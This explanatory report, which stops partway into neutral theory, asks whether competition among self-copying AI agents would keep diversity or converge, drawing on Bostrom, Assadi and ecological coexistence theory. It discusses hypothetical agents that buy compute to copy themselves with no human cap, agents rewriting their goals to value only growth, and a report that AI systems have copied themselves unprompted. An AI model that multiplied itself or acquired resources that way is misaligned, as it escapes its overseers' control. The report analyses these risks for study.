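# Whether competition among AI agents would keep diversity or converge on a few efficient replicators

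## The question and the terms it needs

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that works on a task over many steps and takes actions on its own, such as running code, buying services or sending messages. Like any program, it consists of data, so anyone who has the data can copy it. This invites comparison with living things. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that natural selection operates on systems that compete and vary, that AI agents could be such systems, and that the most successful agents would likely have undesirable traits. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, the evolutionary biologist Eörs Szathmáry and two colleagues warned in PNAS in 2026 that AI systems able to undergo Darwinian evolution may soon emerge.

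Both warnings are about whether the winners would be dangerous. How many kinds of winner there would be is a separate question.

In a hypothetical economy, several thousand AI agents of a few hundred types rent time in the same data centres, use the same electricity supply and sell to the same customers. An agent that earns more than it spends buys computing time for copies of itself, and one that runs out of money shuts down. No government, company or dominant AI caps the number of copies or reserves resources for the weaker types. What would the population look like after a few thousand rounds?

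A population of competing AI agents might stay varied. Some types could survive by serving customers who want cheap answers and others by serving customers who want careful ones, and a type that had become scarce would recover. Alternatively, the few types that most efficiently turn computing time into more copies might crowd out the rest, until the thousands of agents were copies of three or four designs. There are also cases in between, and one that is hard to classify. If a new type swept through the population every month, the population would look uniform on any given day but varied over a year.

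The scenario above is hypothetical. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, got very small language models to reproduce under selection, but judged that lineages of large ones competing for compute and energy are still far off. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, adopt a distinction from Szathmáry's group between human-controlled "breeder" settings and open "ecosystem" settings. The scenario is an ecosystem. A milder form of the process, in which people do the copying, already exists. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) says that competition among developers determines which features of AI systems become common, and *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence* (2026) adds a mechanism in which models that score well get more use and therefore more descendants.

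### Who holds power at the top

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world republic or a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart. In a *multipolar future*, multiple independent powers persist and none can control the rest, for example if five companies each ran a large population of agents and each could fend off the other four.

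Neither definition specifies how much variety there is. Bostrom notes that a singleton could contain an enormous variety of independent agents pursuing different goals, as a liberal state does, and might even promote diversity on purpose. A multipolar future could consist of a thousand copies of one program, each working for itself.

Bostrom allows that a singleton could form by convergence, if all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to accept fundamentally the same values. A multipolar future that lost all its variety of values might then become a singleton without conquest. This presumably requires the agents to want the same state of the world, because a million agents that each want more computing time for *themselves* have the same values in a sense but are still rivals.

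### Copying and competing

Richard Dawkins introduced the word *replicator* to generalise the idea of the gene. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) gives his definition, "anything in the universe of which copies are made", and lists longevity, fecundity and copy-fidelity as the properties he attributed to replicators. This report uses a slightly narrower sense, in which a replicator's features must also affect how often it is copied. A system prompt, the standing instructions that a language model receives before each task, is a replicator if operators reuse the prompts of the agents that make money.

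Dawkins distinguished the replicator from its *vehicle*, the thing that interacts with the environment on its behalf. The distinction affects how many types we count in a population. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, set up populations of twenty agents that all ran on the same model and differed only in their system prompts. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with an altered copy of a successful agent's prompt replaced it. The prompt was the replicator and the working agent was its vehicle. The twenty agents were all one type if classified by their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), but up to twenty types if classified by their prompts.

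*Selection* is change in a population's makeup because some types leave more copies than others. Suppose half the agents are cheap and leave two successors a month, while the other half are careful and leave one. The ratio of cheap to careful agents doubles every month, so the share of cheap agents goes from 1/2 to 2/3 to 4/5, and passes 99.9% after ten months. The argument that cheap agents would take over rests mainly on this arithmetic. Its weak point is the assumption that their two-to-one advantage holds even when careful agents have become so scarce that the customers who want them will pay very high prices.

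Types can also disappear by luck, so the loss of lineages is not by itself evidence of selection. In one condition of their experiment, Pilgrim and colleagues switched selection off by removing two agents at random each round and copying the prompts of random others. After 25 rounds, only about seven of the twenty founders, on average, still had descendants.

*Fitness* is the rate at which a type multiplies in a given environment, relative to its rivals. An agent that needs little memory may have high fitness on cheap hardware and low fitness where customers pay only for correct answers. Hintze defines fitness as the mean number of viable offspring, because copies that cannot reproduce do not count. Two types with the same mean can still grow at different rates. If each agent of one type leaves two successors every month, that type grows fourfold in two months. If each agent of another type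 leaves one successor in the first month and three in the second, that type also averages two but grows only threefold.

The word "fittest" can also lead to a circular argument. If it means "leaves the most copies", then the fittest leave the most copies by definition, and the claim predicts nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* describes the usual solution, along with its difficulties, which is to treat fitness as a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that happens never to break. The fitter type tends to leave more copies but may leave fewer through bad luck. The claim that competing agents would converge therefore needs evidence that the same type multiplies fastest in most environments, and that it still does once it has become common.

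A type's *niche* is the set of resources and conditions on which it can maintain itself. Polechova and Storch (2008), in *Ecological Niche*, describe it as the part of ecological space where a population of the species can persist. If an agent type breaks even only when it runs on cheap night-time electricity and serves customers who can wait until morning, those conditions make up its niche. Colwell and Rangel (2009), in *Hutchinson's duality*, explain how the ecologist G. Evelyn Hutchinson redefined the niche as a property of species rather than of places. In his example of a lake, one species eats large algae in the warm upper water and another eats small algae in the cold water below, while the small algae in the warm water go uneaten. On this view, the number of types that can live in a lake or a market depends partly on the types themselves, and on whether their niches differ enough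 to avoid competitive exclusion, the loss of one of two competitors that depend on the same limiting factor in the same way.

### Takeover and convergence

In a *takeover*, one type or lineage displaces the others within a single population. In *convergence*, separate lineages or populations come to have the same traits. The two are easy to confuse because both end in some kind of sameness, but either can occur without the other.

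Two hypothetical regions, North and South, have their own data centres and customers and no traffic between them. Each starts with four unrelated lineages of equal size. In one possible history, a cheap, fast lineage displaces the other three in North, while a slow, accurate lineage does so in South. Each region has gone through a takeover, but the two have not converged. In another history, all four lineages survive in both regions, but competition pushes them into the same four lines of work: drafting, checking, bargaining and bookkeeping. North and South have then converged without a takeover in either region.

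The placental mole and the marsupial mole, which Colwell and Rangel mention, are a standard example of convergence in biology. They evolved remarkably similar niches from separate ancestry, and neither had to drive out the other. By contrast, if one strain of bacteria sweeps through a flask, that is evidence about takeover. Learning anything about convergence would require comparing it with a second flask that evolved separately.

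### Three kinds of diversity

*Lineage diversity* is variety in agents' ancestry, *functional diversity* is variety in what they do, and *value diversity* is variety in their ultimate goals. A population can have one kind without another. In the market where Pilgrim and colleagues fined agents for wrong answers, descendants of about five founders were still present at the end of an average run, but the agents by then got 94% of their sums right, so the surviving lineages differed little, at least in accuracy. Conversely, a company could further train one base model into a programmer, a tutor and a negotiator, which would share a lineage but differ in function.

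Value diversity is the hardest of the three to observe, because agents with different goals can behave identically. Two agents may send the same invoice, one to enrich its owner and the other to pay for copies of itself. Value diversity may also be the kind people care about most. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, two philosophers writing on how many superintelligent AI systems to expect, imagine that each new system has a ten percent chance of sharing humanity's values. They think a large population, in which about ten percent of systems would share those values, is likely a better bet for humanity than a single winner with a one in ten chance of sharing them.

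But ten percent is the share of systems that are aligned when they are created. Suppose the systems then copy themselves and compete. If the aligned ones leave 5% fewer copies per round than the rest, their share falls below 1% within fifty rounds, and if they leave 5% more, it rises above half. Small differences in fitness can therefore be enough for a varied population to lose its variety.

### Counting types

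The obvious measure of diversity is the number of types present. Leinster's book *Entropy and Diversity* (2020) points out its defect: a plain count makes no distinction between rare and common types and ignores the balance between them. A better measure is the *effective number of types*, the number of equally common types that would give the same diversity as the population observed. If pᵢ is the share of type i, then

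D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ).

The sum, with its minus sign, is the Shannon entropy, which measures how uncertain we would be about the type of an agent picked at random. *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* (2019) stresses that entropy by itself measures uncertainty, in units such as bits, and that taking its exponential turns it into a number of types.

Ten types at 10% each have an entropy of ln 10, about 2.30, and an effective number of 10. If one type instead has 91% and the other nine have 1% each, the large type contributes 0.91 × 0.094, or about 0.086, to the entropy, and the nine small ones together contribute 0.09 × 4.605, or about 0.414. The total is 0.50, so the effective number is e^0.50, or about 1.65. This population still contains ten types, but it is about as diverse as one with only one or two equally common types.

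The exponential of entropy belongs to a family called Hill numbers, which *An information-geometric framework for mapping maximum potential biodiversity* (2026) sets out side by side. Another member, the inverse Simpson concentration, is one divided by the chance that two agents picked at random are of the same type, and it gives still less weight to rare types. Worked out for a takeover in progress, the measures compare as follows:

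| Largest type | Each of the other nine | Types present | Effective number | Inverse Simpson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 55% | 5% | 10 | 5.35 | 3.08 |
| 91% | 1% | 10 | 1.65 | 1.21 |

The plain count does not fall until a type disappears. The effective number has a different limitation. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) notes that Hill numbers treat all types as completely different, however similar they are. Ten system prompts that differ by a comma would count as ten types. The result therefore depends on how one defines a type, and the same population can have an effective number of one by lineage and ten by function.

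### Why look at bacteria and firms

Nobody yet has an open population of freely competing AI agents to study. Microbes, firms and simple programs can serve as substitutes because selection needs only variation, inheritance and unequal multiplication, which all of them can have. They are a poor guide where agents change in ways that organisms cannot. Hintze points out that a language model that makes exact copies of its weight file replicates without evolving. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) adds two departures from the Darwinian pattern: learned improvements pass to later models, and agents control how much effort goes into searching for improvements.

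Researchers disagree about how close AI is to Darwinian evolution. In a commentary on the paper by Szathmáry's group, Boudry called their assessment overstated. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) answered that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, but granted that this is not yet a result of evolution.

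## Which diversity a world of many competing powers is supposed to protect

Defenders of a multipolar future mostly argue that it would be safer or freer than a singleton. In these arguments diversity is a means to safety or freedom, and different arguments require different kinds of it. Some require only that several powers exist, while others require that the powers run different systems or have different goals.

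### The case for many powers

*Multipolar AI is Underrated* is a post from the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that funds work on decentralised AI. It claims that people have neglected the possibility of a multipolar future, not that such a future would be better or likelier, and it lists the dangers of letting one organisation control advanced AI. One is *value lock-in*, in which the controller permanently imposes values that much of the world rejects. Having many powers would protect value diversity by leaving none strong enough to force its values on everyone. It would not stop a power from giving up its own values because keeping them had become too great a competitive disadvantage.

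Another danger on the list is the single point of failure. If one organisation holds all the capability, one accident or theft can bring everything down. Five companies that build their agents on the same model share its flaws, so protection against this danger takes more than a large number of powers. It requires lineage diversity, or at least systems that fail independently. Using one AI to check another requires the same, because two copies of a model may miss the same errors. The post's own example of resilience is the operating-system kernel seL4, a single piece of software that gives each component access only to what it needs, so that an attacker who breaks into one part cannot reach the rest. This example suggests that isolation matters more than the number of owners.

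The post also supports functional diversity. It recommends Comprehensive AI Services, a model in which many specialised systems each do one kind of task and together cover most of what a general AI could do, including AI research. Division of labour would keep the specialists distinct. But the post also recommends incentives to develop them, and Foresight offers grants for this, so the variety would come partly from funders and not from competition alone.

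Another argument is that many powers would last because rivals can combine against a leader. Suppose one AI controls 30% of the world's computing power and five others control 14% each. The leader could beat any one of the five, and each victory would make the next easier. But any three of the five have 42% between them, and they have reason to join forces early because they can foresee that the leader would eventually defeat them all. Experienced players of strategy games behave in much the same way. The coalition fails to stop the leader if the leader can improve itself so quickly that it outgrows the whole coalition before the coalition acts.

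A coalition protects the number of powers. Its members respond to a rival's size, and they care about its goals only if those goals affect their safety. The balance is also steadiest when every member cares a great deal about its relative power, which means the members are already alike in that respect.

The economist Robin Hanson's case against world government depends even less on variety. As Assadi reports in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Hanson observes that organisms, legal systems, software and firms all seem to rot with age, and he worries that a world government without competitors would too. Competition helps because fresh organisations can replace decayed ones. This requires some variety at any moment, but it works by removing the losers. A world in which one efficient design displaced all the others every ten years would avoid rot in Hanson's sense while having little diversity.

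Assadi also quotes the economist Bryan Caplan, who feared that a global totalitarian state could stagnate indefinitely because it would have no outside world to fall behind, compare itself with or borrow ideas from. This argument does depend on powers that differ from one another, but borrowing ideas makes the borrower more like its neighbour.

### Two futures that competition might produce

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, asked what competition would do to a technologically advanced society if nobody steered it. He challenged the assumption that, because evolution has produced minds and culture so far, it will keep producing things we value, though he did not predict disaster.

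The first of his two scenarios, the "mindless outsourcers", begins with *uploads*, software copies of human minds that can copy themselves. Advances in neuroscience then make it possible to separate a mind into modules. An upload buys arithmetic from a specialist supplier, then language, and eventually hires an executive module to make even its personal decisions. Modules that follow a common standard work better together and earn more, which creates pressure to standardise. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, like people who grow their own vegetables, and over time they lose out. The result could be a rich and advanced society that contains no conscious beings.

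The argument's doubtful step is the assumption that minds can easily be split into separate modules. Bostrom admits that a mathematics module might work only with a particular language module, and both only with a particular executive module. Bundles of modules about the size of a human mind could then remain the most efficient, but he sees no compelling reason to count on this.

This future need not be uniform. Bostrom allows for several competing standards, with some modules specialising in translation between them. He also allows for niches that suit single modules, vast colonies of modules, or minds as complex as ours but built quite differently. Functional diversity might be greater than it is today. Counting agents by what they do would miss that nobody in that world could enjoy or care about anything.

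In the second scenario, "all-work-and-no-fun", the agents remain conscious but do nothing except work. Bostrom writes that humour, love, play and art helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but may not help future agents. The fittest agents might be those that spend their lives on drudgery to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom argues that competition has not already done this to us because humans are in an *evolutionary disequilibrium*, meaning that our desires do not fit present conditions. Most of us have far fewer children than we could, and children take many years to grow up, so the economy has been able to grow faster than the population and average income has risen. Uploads and AIs would remove the delay, since a copy is fully grown from the start. A population that doubled every day would grow about a billionfold in a month, and no economy could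 grow that fast. Unless society limited copying, income would fall towards subsistence, leaving agents no resources for art.

### Two senses of losing

Bostrom calls agents *eudaemonic* if they keep their consciousness and their interest in things other than work. He says competitors could beat them in two senses. In one, the competitors gradually take their resources and the eudaemonic agents die out. In the other, the eudaemonic agents survive, perhaps in undiminished numbers, but their shares of the population and its wealth keep shrinking.

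Suppose a population starts with a million eudaemonic agents and a million that care only about multiplying. If the second group doubles ten times while the first stays the same size, the eudaemonic share falls from 50% to just under 0.1%. If we classify agents by their values, the effective number of types drops from 2 to about 1.01, even though no eudaemonic agent has died or lost anything it owned.

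Bostrom regards the shrinking share as a disaster too, because the multipliers would use up matter and energy that could have supported worthwhile lives. People who mainly want art and friendship to continue somewhere might be less troubled. The choice between a plain count of types and a weighted one is therefore partly ethical. Bostrom also questions whether a tiny minority could in practice keep its property for long among much richer neighbours.

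### Why Bostrom turned to a singleton

If unguided competition leads to one of these futures, Bostrom sees only two remedies. One is to stop the pure multipliers from arising. Error-free copying would not prevent them, since some people alive today would happily make many copies of themselves and give up leisure to get ahead.

The other remedy is for society to tax outsourcing and subsidise eudaemonic minds until they multiply fastest in at least some niche. Bostrom does not want to eliminate the other types, many of which would be harmless or useful. He also does not expect a free market to protect the eudaemonic type unaided, because property rights may fail and values may drift over generations. The survival of eudaemonic agents into the far future is also a public good, so everyone might want it but leave others to pay for it.

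Any single country could adopt the tax, but selection would then act among countries. Suppose one power grows by 5% a year, while its neighbour devotes a tenth of its growth to music and grows by 4.5%. After about 145 years, the neighbour's size relative to its rival will have halved. If the two are instead populations of uploads that grow by 100% and 90% a day, this takes about two weeks. Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution, because it has no outside competitor to outgrow it when it spends on things other than growth.

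Bostrom also acknowledges a serious difficulty with the ecological part of his argument. Competitive exclusion suggests that the less efficient type would die out, but he says it is "not at all clear" that this would happen among advanced agents, because they can form alliances, as plants and animals in such a struggle cannot. Advanced agents might even bind themselves permanently, perhaps by letting others scan their minds and verify their motives. If a war for resources broke out, rival coalitions would compete for unaffiliated agents, and some eudaemonic agents could support the eventual winner in return for lasting security.

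In that case a less efficient type survives because its support was valuable at the right moment. This is an exception to competitive exclusion, but it depends on commitments that nobody can break and on a war that does not kill everyone. This outcome also ends the multipolar world because, as Bostrom points out, a permanent alliance able to enforce basic laws on all its members would in effect be a singleton. He would prefer to create one without the war.

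### Competition without a chooser

Assadi studies a broader possibility, an *evolutionary future*, in which competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. His historical example is agriculture. Farming fed more people per area of land than hunting and gathering, so farmers tended to win fights over territory, even though early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming, and after thousands of years nearly everyone was a farmer.

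Three things could prevent such a future, in Assadi's view: a world government, strong coordination among independent powers, or technology that strongly favours defence over attack. If at least one of them is necessary, the chance of an evolutionary future is no lower than the chance that all three are absent:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others).

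Someone who put these at 60%, 60% and 70% would have to accept a chance of at least 25%. Assadi doesn't defend any particular figures, but argues that dismissing the danger requires great confidence that at least one of the three safeguards will exist.

One objection is that many inefficient or arbitrary practices survive today. Assadi mentions political constitutions, features of the world religions, and the strict rules that many countries apply to nuclear power. He answers that present conditions may be unusual, because people live far above subsistence and can keep up such practices, and because technology changes too quickly for any practice to stay advantageous long enough to displace the others. The second reason is weaker for agents that copy themselves within hours. Hundreds of generations could pass between one change of technology and the next, which would give the most advantageous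 practice plenty of time to displace the rest.

Of the safeguards, strong defence best fits what multipolarity's defenders hope for, because it requires neither a common ruler nor an agreement. Assadi's example is the Andaman Islanders in the Indian Ocean. Before farming peoples had the ships to reach them, the sea protected their way of life, as a strong defence would have, by keeping competitors away. If many independent powers can ignore one another, they can preserve ways of living that would put them at a disadvantage in competition. This does not show that competition among them preserves variety.

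### From many powers to many values

Competing powers can lose their differences even if they all survive. Bostrom expects that powers which foresee defeat may cut back on eudaemonic activities before any rival overruns them. Ten states or companies could each drop whatever slows their growth and end up as the same kind of power, though all ten remained independent. Neither a veto on conquest nor a coalition against the leader would prevent this convergence, because it doesn't require a takeover.

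Agents that can rewrite their own goals might converge further. An agent that values both beauty and growth will sometimes sacrifice growth for beauty. If these sacrifices noticeably slow its multiplication, agents that have edited themselves to value only growth will become a larger share of the population. Specialists in law, medicine and engineering could all make this change and still do work as different as before. The argument is weaker for values that barely slow growth, or for agents that want growth now only as a means to something else later.

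Imitation can also reduce diversity, even with little competitive pressure. Assadi notes that very different countries have adopted similar rules on human cloning, and reports Hanson's suggestion that national elites are merging into one global elite that might eventually act as a world government. Parties who want the same things would find it easier to coordinate because they have less to bargain over. Coordination strong enough to protect many different values may therefore be hardest to achieve where values differ most.

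A singleton that chose to promote diversity could be more varied than the world of ten similar powers. In Bostrom's account, it could use its laws to subsidise whatever competition would otherwise remove, and it could permit experiments, intervening only if one threatened its constitution. This variety would last only as long as the singleton wanted it, and Bostrom warns that creating a singleton might increase the risk of permanent, worldwide oppression. Independent powers offer some protection against that, because a value that one suppresses may survive in another.

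How well having many powers protects diversity depends on whether they compete for the same resources and markets. When Bostrom argues that selection reappears among powers, he assumes that faster-growing powers can displace slower ones. A power that lived on resources its rivals could not use, or sold something they could not make, might keep a resource-intensive way of life without falling behind.

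## When ecology predicts exclusion and when it predicts coexistence

Ecologists have studied for about a century when competitors that share resources can coexist. In the early 1930s, the Soviet biologist Georgii Gause grew three species of *Paramecium*, a single-celled organism, in tubes of liquid containing bacteria and yeast. According to a textbook summary, Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?*, each species reached a stable population when grown alone. *P. caudatum*, which fed mainly on floating bacteria, died out when grown with *P. aurelia*, which had the same main food, but survived with *P. bursaria*, which fed mainly on yeast.

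Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media on the growth*, found that the losing species, *P. caudatum*, multiplied faster than *P. aurelia* but was worse at withstanding waste products. *P. caudatum* therefore had the advantage only if the outcome depended on using up food quickly. Similarly, the type of AI agent that spreads fastest through an empty market may lose once the market is crowded.

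### Complete competitors

In *The Competitive Exclusion Principle*, Hardin (1960) summarized the principle as "Complete competitors cannot coexist." If two populations that do not interbreed live in the same place and do the same thing there, the one that multiplies even slightly faster will eventually displace the other completely. Hardin thought that one always would multiply faster, because no two rates of multiplication are exactly equal.

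He illustrated this with an imaginary savings bank that pays one depositor 2% a year and another 2.01%. Whenever their combined savings reach two million dollars, the bank confiscates one million, taking from each depositor in proportion to his holdings. The depositor with the higher rate eventually ends up with all the money, but if the two start with equal sums, he needs about 47,000 years to own 99% of it. Agents that copied themselves every hour would go through 47,000 rounds of copying in a little over five years, which is still long enough for the technology to change and reverse the advantage.

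Exclusion may also be easier to predict than the winner. The biologist Thomas Park spent more than a decade putting two species of flour beetle together in closed containers. Hardin reports that one species always eliminated the other, but that under some fixed conditions the winner varied between trials. Park and his colleagues later also recorded cases of coexistence, which they found hard to interpret. So even if a single type of agent takes over each market, different markets could end up with different types.

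Hardin admitted that no experiment could refute the principle by itself. If two similar species coexist, ecologists assume that they have overlooked some difference and look again. He compared this to Newton's first law, which physicists also test only as part of a larger theory. Cole (1960) replied in *Competitive Exclusion* that the principle as usually formulated had little justification and could lead people to neglect important evidence. A forecast that AI agents will converge unless they differ enough can be refuted only if someone specifies in advance how to measure the differences and how much is enough.

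### How many types a set of limiting factors can support

The simplest theory assumes that a single factor limits every type, that the environment is constant and well mixed, and that competition has enough time to finish. When that factor is a shared resource, the type that can persist at the lowest level of it outcompetes the others. Ecologists call this the R* rule (Simha, 2022). In a market, the price per task could act as the resource. If cheap agents break even at three cents and careful agents at four, cheap agents keep multiplying until their extra supply pushes the price down to three cents, and by then the careful agents are losing money.

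Vito Volterra's work of 1928 suggested that two species limited by one resource could not coexist indefinitely. Later authors extended this to n species on fewer than n resources, and in 1970 the ecologist Simon Levin extended it to n species with fewer than n *limiting factors* (Armstrong and McGehee, 1980, *Competitive Exclusion*). Barabás, D'Andrea and Stump (2018), in *Chesson's coexistence theory*, define a limiting factor as any variable that affects a population's growth and depends on how large or how common the populations are. Predators and hiding places can be limiting factors, as can food.

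A simple model that Barabás and colleagues use for another purpose shows why the bound holds. Let type j grow at the rate bⱼF − mⱼ, where F is the amount of the resource, bⱼ is the growth that the type gets from each unit and mⱼ is its death rate. Its population stays constant only if F = mⱼ/bⱼ. If one type needs F to be 3 and another needs it to be 4, no value of F keeps both constant. A second limiting factor could offset the difference, so that both stay constant. With n types and fewer than n factors, there are more conditions than adjustable quantities, so all the conditions could be met only by coincidence.

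Levin's bound sets only a maximum on the number of types that can coexist, so an environment with five limiting factors may hold only two types. The bound is also weak if we count factors generously. Barabás and colleagues allow each species' abundance to count as a limiting factor, and n species always have n abundances. The bound therefore restricts a population of agents only if there is reason to think that few things limit them, such as computing time and paying customers alone.

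The argument has another gap. Armstrong and McGehee (1976), in *Coexistence of Species Competing for Shared Resources*, showed that earlier proofs had all assumed that growth rates are linear functions of the resources, as in the model above. Without this assumption, they constructed a model in which any number of species can coexist on four resources. They concluded that the principle applies only to coexistence at fixed population sizes, so it can fail when populations keep rising and falling.

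### The Lotka–Volterra equations

The standard model of two competitors takes its name from Volterra and Alfred Lotka. It leaves out the resources and describes directly how each population slows the other's growth:

dN₁/dt = r₁N₁ [1 − (N₁ + α₁₂N₂)/K₁]

dN₂/dt = r₂N₂ [1 − (N₂ + α₂₁N₁)/K₂]

N₁ and N₂ are the sizes of the two populations, and r₁ and r₂ are their growth rates without crowding. K₁ and K₂ are their *carrying capacities*, the size each would reach alone. The competition coefficient α₁₂ measures how much one more member of type 2 slows type 1's growth, compared with one more member of type 1. According to LibreTexts' *Lotka Volterra formulation*, a coefficient of 1/2 means that two individuals of type 2 have the same effect on type 1 as one individual of type 1.

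Let type 1 be cheap agents and type 2 careful agents, in a market that could support 100 cheap agents or 80 careful ones. Suppose both competition coefficients are 0.5, perhaps because many customers want only one kind of agent. Both populations are constant when

N₁ + 0.5N₂ = 100 and N₂ + 0.5N₁ = 80.

The solution is 80 cheap agents and 40 careful ones. The market now holds 120 agents, more than either type could reach alone, because the two partly serve different customers.

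If both coefficients are 0.9, the same calculation gives a negative number of careful agents, so the two types cannot coexist. A hundred cheap agents crowd the careful type as much as 90 of its own members would, but the market supports only 80 careful agents. Even if careful agents start with the whole market, 80 of them crowd the cheap type only as much as 72 of its own members would, so a few cheap newcomers could multiply until they displaced all the careful agents.

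A theory can predict coexistence without predicting much diversity. The careful type survives at any shared coefficient below 0.8, but at 0.79 there are about 98 cheap agents and fewer than three careful ones. The effective number of types is then 1.13, compared with 1.89 when the coefficients are 0.5.

### Growth when rare

The calculations with 80 and 100 agents are an example of a general test. *Mechanisms of Maintenance of Species Diversity* (Chesson, 2000) measures stable coexistence by how fast each species recovers from low density. We remove one type, let the other settle at its normal size, and then reintroduce a few individuals of the missing type. If each type increases when it is rare, neither can drive the other out.

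Gause and colleagues could observe who won, but the test also makes it possible to say why. Song, Barabás and Saavedra (2019), in *On the Consequences of the Interdependence of Stabilizing and Equalizing Mechanisms*, set out the form that it takes in Chesson's theory for two species:

ρ < κ₁/κ₂ < 1/ρ.

Here ρ is the *niche overlap*, which measures how strongly the types compete with each other compared with how strongly each competes with itself. The *fitness ratio*, κ₁/κ₂, measures how much better type 1 copes with competition overall. In the notation used above,

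ρ = √(α₁₂α₂₁) and κ₁/κ₂ = (K₁/K₂) √(α₂₁/α₁₂).

The left-hand inequality holds exactly when type 1 can grow from rarity, and the right-hand inequality holds exactly when type 2 can.

In the example, the coefficients are equal, so the fitness ratio is 100/80, or 1.25. When the overlap is 0.5, coexistence requires a ratio between 0.5 and 2, so the two types coexist. When the overlap is 0.9, coexistence requires a ratio between 0.9 and about 1.11. The ratio of 1.25 is too high, so the careful agents cannot recover when they become rare.

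Anything that preserves diversity in this model must either reduce the overlap or bring the fitness ratio closer to 1. Chesson calls the first effect *stabilising* and the second *equalising*. Equalising effects are not enough by themselves, because coexistence at an overlap of exactly 1 would require a ratio both greater and less than 1. But they reduce how much stabilisation the types need. A subsidy that raised the careful type's carrying capacity from 80 to 95 would cut the ratio to about 1.05, and the two types could then coexist even with an overlap of 0.9.

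"Fitness" in the fitness ratio does not mean how fast a type multiplies, and neither r₁ nor r₂ appears in the condition. In this model, copying speed affects which type fills an empty market, but not which type remains once the market is full. If careful agents copied themselves ten times as fast as cheap ones and all the other numbers stayed the same, the careful agents would still lose at an overlap of 0.9.

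If the overlap is greater than 1, each type limits its rival more than it limits itself. When both coefficients are 1.5, neither type can invade a market the other already fills, so whichever is established first stays, as happens under increasing returns.

These results are harder to apply than they look. Song and colleagues show that in models that explicitly include resources, reducing niche overlap almost always changes the fitness ratio too. Careful agents that moved to hospital work would meet fewer cheap rivals, but they might also find fewer customers. The condition also has no simple version for many types. Even if each of several types can invade when rare, an invasion may cause further extinctions. Conversely, three types may persist together when no two of them could, as in rock-paper-scissors. Barabás and colleagues say that communities with many species or complex dynamics usually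 can't be analyzed with the theory, and a large population of AI agents could well have both many types and complex dynamics.

### The paradox of the plankton

Phytoplankton are microscopic organisms that drift in lakes and seas and live on light and dissolved nutrients. In *The Paradox of the Plankton*, Hutchinson (1961) asked how so many species could coexist in water with little structure while competing for the same sorts of materials. Nutrients are scarce in summer, so competition should be severe. If competitive exclusion applied, one species should have outcompeted all the others. Because the principle follows mathematically from its premises, Hutchinson reasoned that any valid exception must violate at least one premise.

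He most doubted the premise that competition reaches equilibrium. If competition finishes long before the seasons change, one species wins. If the two take about equally long, conditions may stop favoring the leading species before it has won. If conditions change much faster than competition works, one species still excludes the others, but it must cope with the whole range of conditions. A fluctuating environment therefore does not always protect diversity. Where one type does slightly better over the whole cycle, fluctuations may only delay its victory.

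Fluctuations can protect types permanently if different types do well at different times and can survive their bad periods. Suppose a market has a fixed number of places for agents, and half of them fall vacant each month. A rare type produces four times as many applicants per agent as the common type in one month, and a quarter as many in the next. It multiplies by 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 in the good month and by 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 in the bad month, so it grows by 56% over the two. If the other type later became rare, it would gain just as much. Ecologists call this the *storage effect*, because the agents that keep their places store the gains of good months.

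If every place fell vacant each month, the rare type would multiply by 4 and then by 1/4, and gain nothing. The rare type is protected because both places last and the types differ permanently in which months suit them. *Co-existence in phytoplankton*, a dissertation on two reservoirs, similarly reports that, under current theory, disturbance does not make niche differences unimportant.

Predators can also keep types coexisting if they concentrate on whichever type is most common, because rare types then lose a smaller share of their members. Suppose two types would grow by 12% and 10% a month, but each month attackers destroy a percentage of each type equal to 20 times its share of the population. The faster-growing type gains ground only until it makes up 55% of the population. It then loses 11% a month while the other loses 9%, so both grow by 1%. Hackers who write attacks for the most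 widely used agent might have this effect.

However, Chesson and Kuang, in *The interaction between predation and competition*, found that predation and competition are equally able to limit or promote diversity. A predator that attacks every type alike gives no advantage to rare types, and it may eliminate those that are worst at surviving attacks. Predation therefore promotes diversity only if the types differ permanently in a way that matters to the attacker. Two agents that differ in name but share a security flaw would gain no protection from becoming rare, because an attack that works on one would work on the other.

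Trade-offs also preserve diversity only if the environment permanently rewards both sides. No species of plankton can be best at everything, so one may use phosphorus efficiently and another nitrogen. An environment can reward both by supplying resources in different proportions in different places, which Tilman lists as one explanation for high diversity. Gause's *P. caudatum* and *P. aurelia* had a trade-off between fast growth and tolerance of waste, but one still eliminated the other.

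In some models a trade-off supports an unlimited number of species. Adler and Mosquera (2000) studied one in which better competitors have higher mortality. They found that if the function describing competitive advantage is smooth enough, only a discrete set of species can coexist, with gaps between them. Unlimited diversity requires a more abrupt rule, such as one under which even a slightly better competitor always wins. Because the result depends on this rule, it seems a fragile basis for expecting thousands of types of AI agents to coexist.

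Tilman considered the paradox solved in the sense that theorists had found many mechanisms that could produce high diversity. But he wrote that it was still a mystery how hundreds of plant species and thousands of insect species actually coexist on a hectare of rainforest.

### When only chance removes types

The ecologist Stephen Hubbell proposed that species might coexist because they are so alike. In his *neutral theory*, individuals of every species have the same chances of reproducing and dying, so each species' numbers rise and fall at random until it dies out. New species replace those that disappear.

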